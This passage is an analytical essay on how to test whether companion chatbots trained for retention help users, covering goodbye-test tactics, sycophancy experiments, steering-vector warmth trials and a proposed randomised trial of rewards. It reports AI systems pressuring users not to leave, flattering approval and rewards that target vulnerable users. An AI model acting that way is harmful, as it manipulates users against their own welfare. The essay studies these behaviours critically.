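Human politeness could produce much of the behaviour in the goodbye test. People say "leaving already?" to guests out of politeness, and language models learn from human conversation. To measure this, researchers could ask people to play the same characters and answer the same farewells, then have coders judge the replies without knowing who wrote them. If people used one of the six tactics in 25% of replies, ordinary human habits could account for Character.AI's 26.5% but not for Talkie's 57%. The study by De Freitas and colleagues has no such baseline. When developers release the version of a model from before RLHF, an auditor can also check whether it already used these tactics.

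The character may affect the results more than the app does. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose at random from the popular characters on the screen, and a jealous vampire who grabs the user's arm may only be following its description. Testing every app with the same plain character would remove this difference, but it might also hide some of what the auditor is looking for, because characters may become popular by being hard to leave. In that case, an app that displays the most-used characters first would be selecting for retention, regardless of what its underlying model had learned.

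Operators' instructions can change behaviour as much as training can. HumaneBench tests whether assistants protect users' wellbeing under different instructions. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, two-thirds of the models became harmful when told to disregard wellbeing, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet were among the four that continued to protect it. The same trained model can therefore look caring in one product and exploitative in another. When an API allows it, testers can separate the effects of training from those of the operator's instructions by removing the system prompt, as in the teaser test, but most users of a companion app cannot do this.

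Finally, an assistant may ask someone to stay because they still need help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) studies conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts has refused to contact anybody else. Its coding rules record separately whether a reply offers to keep talking and whether it approves of the user confiding only in the chatbot. According to the rules, almost every model makes the offer, which isn't counted as endorsing that reliance. If such a user typed "goodnight", a reply that only said goodnight back would pass the goodbye test but could be a serious failure. Coders in a farewell study would therefore have to record what the user still needed as well as whether the reply asked them to stay.

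## Trials that measure whether use helps people

Researchers can tell from conversation logs whether an assistant lets people leave, but not whether talking to it helped them. Every proxy a company computes from its own product has this limit. Users who have left produce no data, and a product can change the data without affecting users' lives, as when simulated Ash users mentioned less distress to a chatbot trained for agreement. To check a proxy, researchers need to measure an outcome outside the product for everyone, including people who have stopped using it.

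Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't show whether use helps people, even with a good outcome measure. People choose how much to use an assistant, and their reasons often affect how they fare. Randomly assigning people to versions of the assistant removes this problem, but researchers still have to measure benefit. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a small pilot of mindfulness training, participants met the weekly practice target in 71.4% of weeks with one chatbot and 42.3% with another. The researchers did not interpret the chat metrics as signs of clinical response.

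### What the questionnaires can miss

| Measure | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ULS-8 | How lonely a person feels (1–4) | Whether a chatbot has replaced time with people |
| LSNS-6 | Contact with family and friends (0–5) | How good that contact is |
| ADS-9, adapted to chatbots | Distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot (1–5) | Dependence that the user doesn't recognise |
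| PCUS | Excessive or compulsive chatbot use (1–5) | Wasted time that the user doesn't see as a problem |
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression over two weeks (0–27) | Benefits to people who weren't depressed |

A trial needs several of these, because someone can feel less lonely while seeing fewer friends. Timing also matters, because a PHQ-9 completed a week after someone starts using an app also covers the week before they started. Asking people how they used to feel avoids a baseline survey but depends on their memory. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), a study of Ash users, counted people as improved if they said they felt at least somewhat better than six months earlier.

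### The OpenAI and MIT studies

In November 2024, OpenAI invited users of ChatGPT's voice mode to take a short survey, and 4,076 responded. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) compared 1,743 heavy users with 2,333 randomly chosen users. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though few people in either group did. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on the website. It asked how people saw ChatGPT, so it can't establish whether ChatGPT had helped them.

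OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab also ran a 28-day experiment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Participants used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished.

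| Comparison | Did the researchers randomise it? | Main results (regression coefficients) |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging voice against text, at equal daily use | The voice, but not daily use | Less loneliness (−0.03), dependence (−0.11) and problematic use (−0.04) |
| Personal against free choice of topics, at equal daily use | The topic, but not daily use | More loneliness (+0.03), less dependence (−0.06) |
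| More daily use against less | No | More loneliness (+0.03) and dependence (+0.10), less contact with people (−0.05) |
| End of the month against the start | No | Slightly less loneliness and less contact with people |

The widely reported link between heavy use and worse outcomes is in the third row, so it is a correlation. Every participant used a chatbot, so the changes in the last row might reflect holidays or the season, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

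The first two rows are hard to interpret because the analysis adjusted for daily use, which the engaging voice increased to 6.16 minutes, compared with 4.35 for text. Suppose the voice lowers dependence by 0.11 points at equal use, while each extra minute a day raises it by 0.06. The extra 1.81 minutes would then add about 0.11 points and cancel the benefit. A retention objective might harm people by prolonging their use, and an analysis that holds use constant would leave out that harm.

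The first measurements of dependence and problematic use also came at the end of week one, so any effect that appeared within days became part of the baseline. Dependence averaged 1.45 and problematic use 1.20 at that point, close to the bottom of their scales, which left the trial little room to detect a reduction in either.

### Ash's users and the opposite correlation

People who used Ash more tended to improve more. Wolfe and colleagues estimated from users' conversations that depression improved by 0.54 standard deviations among the heaviest users (1.6% of the total) and by 0.13 among early dropouts. The 298 people who answered questionnaires improved by 0.51 standard deviations on depression and 0.57 on anxiety.

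Those 298 people are 0.3% of the 102,684 users studied, and the study had no comparison group without Ash. People often look for help when they feel worst, so many would have improved anyway. Some were probably getting other treatment. In a separate Ash study, 36.4% of participants took psychiatric medication and 23.9% were in psychotherapy, according to The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*. In that study, participants with more active days had a larger fall in depression, but active days didn't predict change in anxiety. Half the participants improved little or not at all.

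*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), another before-and-after study of Ash, included only the 1,284 people who completed both the first and week-four assessments. It therefore left out anyone who stopped answering, whether satisfied or frustrated.

Slingshot's head of research is one of Wolfe's co-authors, and OpenAI employees helped run both ChatGPT studies. Both companies have a commercial interest in favourable results, but OpenAI's researchers reported an unfavourable correlation. The difference between the users may matter more, because the ChatGPT trial paid people from the general population to take part, whereas people usually install Ash because they want help.

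### How selection can produce either sign

Two invented examples show how the comparison can go wrong in either direction. In the first, light use of a chatbot lowers anyone's loneliness by 0.1 points, and heavy use lowers it by 0.2. Half of the users are having a bad month that would otherwise raise their loneliness by 0.4 points, and 80% of them become heavy users, compared with 20% of the others.

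In the second example, an app has no effect on depression. Half of its users are determined to get better and would improve by 4 points on the PHQ-9 whatever they did, while the rest would improve by 1 point. Again, 80% of the determined users and 20% of the others become heavy users.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Apparent effect of heavy use | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in loneliness | +0.12 | −0.02 | Harmful | Helpful |
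| Improvement in depression | 3.4 points | 1.6 points | Helpful | None |

Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start wouldn't correct the first example, because the bad month begins afterwards. Heavy use can also look worse than it is when people recover and stop using the assistant, because they then count as light users.

Longer studies help show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and that use seemed to make them lonelier later. But an event such as a divorce could also produce this pattern, by increasing chatbot use first and loneliness some months later.

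In August 2026, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI announced a study under the headline *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. In the study, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and measured their general wellbeing. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing, but people who used them more intensively had higher wellbeing overall.

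The researchers accept that low wellbeing may lead people to seek companionship from a chatbot, so the study can't show that companions make anything worse. In the study's regression, more intense use went with higher wellbeing, and more strongly for people with smaller social networks. The coefficient linking intensity to wellbeing was 0.25 for people with average networks and 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36 for people with networks one standard deviation smaller. These results fit poorly with Stanford HAI's announcement, which reports that intense use among people with small networks went with poor wellbeing.

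### Wanting the assistant more and liking it less

The best evidence that people can want more of an assistant without benefiting from it comes from a trial that randomised the assistant's behaviour. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the same Llama model. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The researchers work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

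The researchers created the versions using a direction they found in the model's internal activity that corresponded to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding it made the assistant warmer and more likely to talk about its own feelings or experiences, while subtracting it made the assistant formal and distant. The table compares people assigned to the two warmer versions with those assigned to the two colder ones.

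| Outcome | Difference, warmer minus colder | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging it was (0–100) | +7.4 | Lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant | Little change |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 | Gap grew |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | Compared at the end |
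| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) | Compared at the end |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) | Compared at the end |

The warmer versions made people more attached and more interested in future AI companionship, but did not measurably improve their health. More than half of these versions' lead in appeal disappeared within the month, so a launch test based on one conversation would have overestimated their appeal. The moderately warm version was the most appealing and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put some people off.

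Kirk and colleagues also tracked changes within each person and found that for 23.0% of participants, sadness at the end of conversations increased while liking for the assistant fell. They estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 assigned to a warmer version instead of a colder one. These figures may overstate dependence, because sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and missing something after a month of daily use isn't necessarily unhealthy.

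At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. In a parallel study where people had only one conversation, the odds of choosing to say goodbye were half as high. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so the longer exposure may not explain the whole difference.

People assigned to discuss emotional matters ended with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those assigned to discuss politics, but they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations may have taken up time that could have been better spent, without doing direct harm.

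Everyone in the trial had the same schedule, so it couldn't measure whether the warmer versions would have brought people back more often, or whether the extra visits would have hurt them. That is a large gap in a test of retention objectives. The trial also varied one trait, warmth, directly, whereas an assistant trained on return visits might learn a different habit.

### Preferring the assistant that approves

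In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Stanford measured both preference and a possible harm in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute where a Reddit community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives to GPT-4o over eight rounds of chat. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

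After the live chats, people who had talked to the approving assistant rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. Yet they rated the assistant's answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. If intentions predict return visits, a company choosing between the versions by return rate would have released the approving one.

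It is less certain whether that version served people worse. In the imagined disputes, the community's verdict is some evidence that an apology was due, but the live chats concerned ambiguous conflicts, and no one else judged who was right. The comparison assistant was also instructed to disapprove rather than stay neutral, so it may have talked some participants into apologising when they weren't at fault.

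The "dependence" in the title refers to people's trust in the assistant and their intention to use it again, measured after one exchange. Cheng and colleagues didn't use a dependence scale or observe whether anyone returned. Their results show that an assistant's approval can raise a retention proxy while making people less willing to repair a relationship, but they don't show how those relationships fared.

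### A trial of the reward itself

A decisive trial would randomise the reward used in training and measure retention and welfare in the same people. No known published trial has done this over weeks of use, although the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues compared two rewards in a single session with 200 people. A longer trial could work as follows:

1. Train three versions from the same starting model. Add predicted return visits to the reward for one, and predicted answers to a delayed welfare survey to the reward for another. Leave both out for the third.
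2. Recruit volunteers and measure their loneliness, social contact, depression and wellbeing before they first use the assistant.
3. Assign them at random to one of the versions or to a group that gets no assistant.
4. Let them use it as much or as little as they like for 12 weeks. Record every return visit, and survey everyone at weeks 4 and 12, including those who have stopped.
5. End access for everyone, then repeat the survey after one week and again after eight.

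The main analysis should compare people by the version they were assigned, without adjusting for how much they used it. The group without an assistant shows whether using any version helps. The table covers the comparison between the version trained on return visits and the one trained without either addition.

| Return visits | Welfare | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Higher | The reward increased both, and return visits were a reasonable proxy here |
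| Higher | No meaningful difference | The extra visits brought no measurable benefit |
| Higher | Lower | The reward retained people at their expense |
| No higher | Lower | The reward did harm that return rates would have missed |

The surveys taken after access ends help distinguish a lost benefit from withdrawal. If people feel worse after one week but have recovered by the eighth, they were probably missing a habit. If they are still worse off than the group that never had an assistant, either stopping or the earlier use may have done lasting harm. People who learned something useful should keep the benefit after they stop. The surveys should also ask people who left early whether they still needed help.

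The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − ρ²) / d²,

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between a person's scores before and after. The two constants give 80% power at the 5% significance level. The table assumes that ρ is 0.8. Its last two columns use the completion rates from the trial by Kirk and colleagues and from the OpenAI and MIT trial.

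| Difference (d) | Completed, ignoring first survey | Completed, using first survey | Recruited if 89% finish | Recruited if 39% finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 140 | 160 | 370 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 570 | 640 | 1,460 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 | 2,540 | 5,850 |

Researchers can easily underestimate how many participants they need. Cheng's team aimed to detect a difference of 0.1 with 800 people in the live chats for their 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Without a baseline survey, 400 people per version give 80% power only for a difference of about 0.2. The differences they found were large enough that this didn't matter, but training could have a much smaller effect on welfare.

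Detecting a rise of 2.6 percentage points in seven-day returns, like the one in Ash's live test, takes up to 5,800 people per group. Four groups of 5,850, or 23,400 people in total, would therefore be large enough for both outcomes even if only 39% (about 9,000 people) completed the surveys. The OpenAI and MIT trial paid $100 to each person who completed it, and paying the same here would cost about $900,000. Dropout could still bias the results, so it would be better to recruit fewer people and spend more on follow-up.

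Two training runs with the same reward can produce different assistants, so a trial with one run per reward can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the run, however many people take part. Suppose the runs' effects on welfare vary with a standard deviation of 0.02. This variation alone adds an uncertainty of about ±0.055 to a comparison of two rewards with one run each, or about ±0.03 with three runs each.

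An average can also hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found in simulation. If a reward lowers the welfare of 5% of users by half a standard deviation and leaves everyone else unaffected, the average falls by only 0.025 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 9,000 completed surveys per group. A trial that recruited only the vulnerable users would need about 23 per group, but researchers would have to know in advance how to recognise them. Until they do, they could recruit extra people who score high on loneliness or depression and report that group's results separately.
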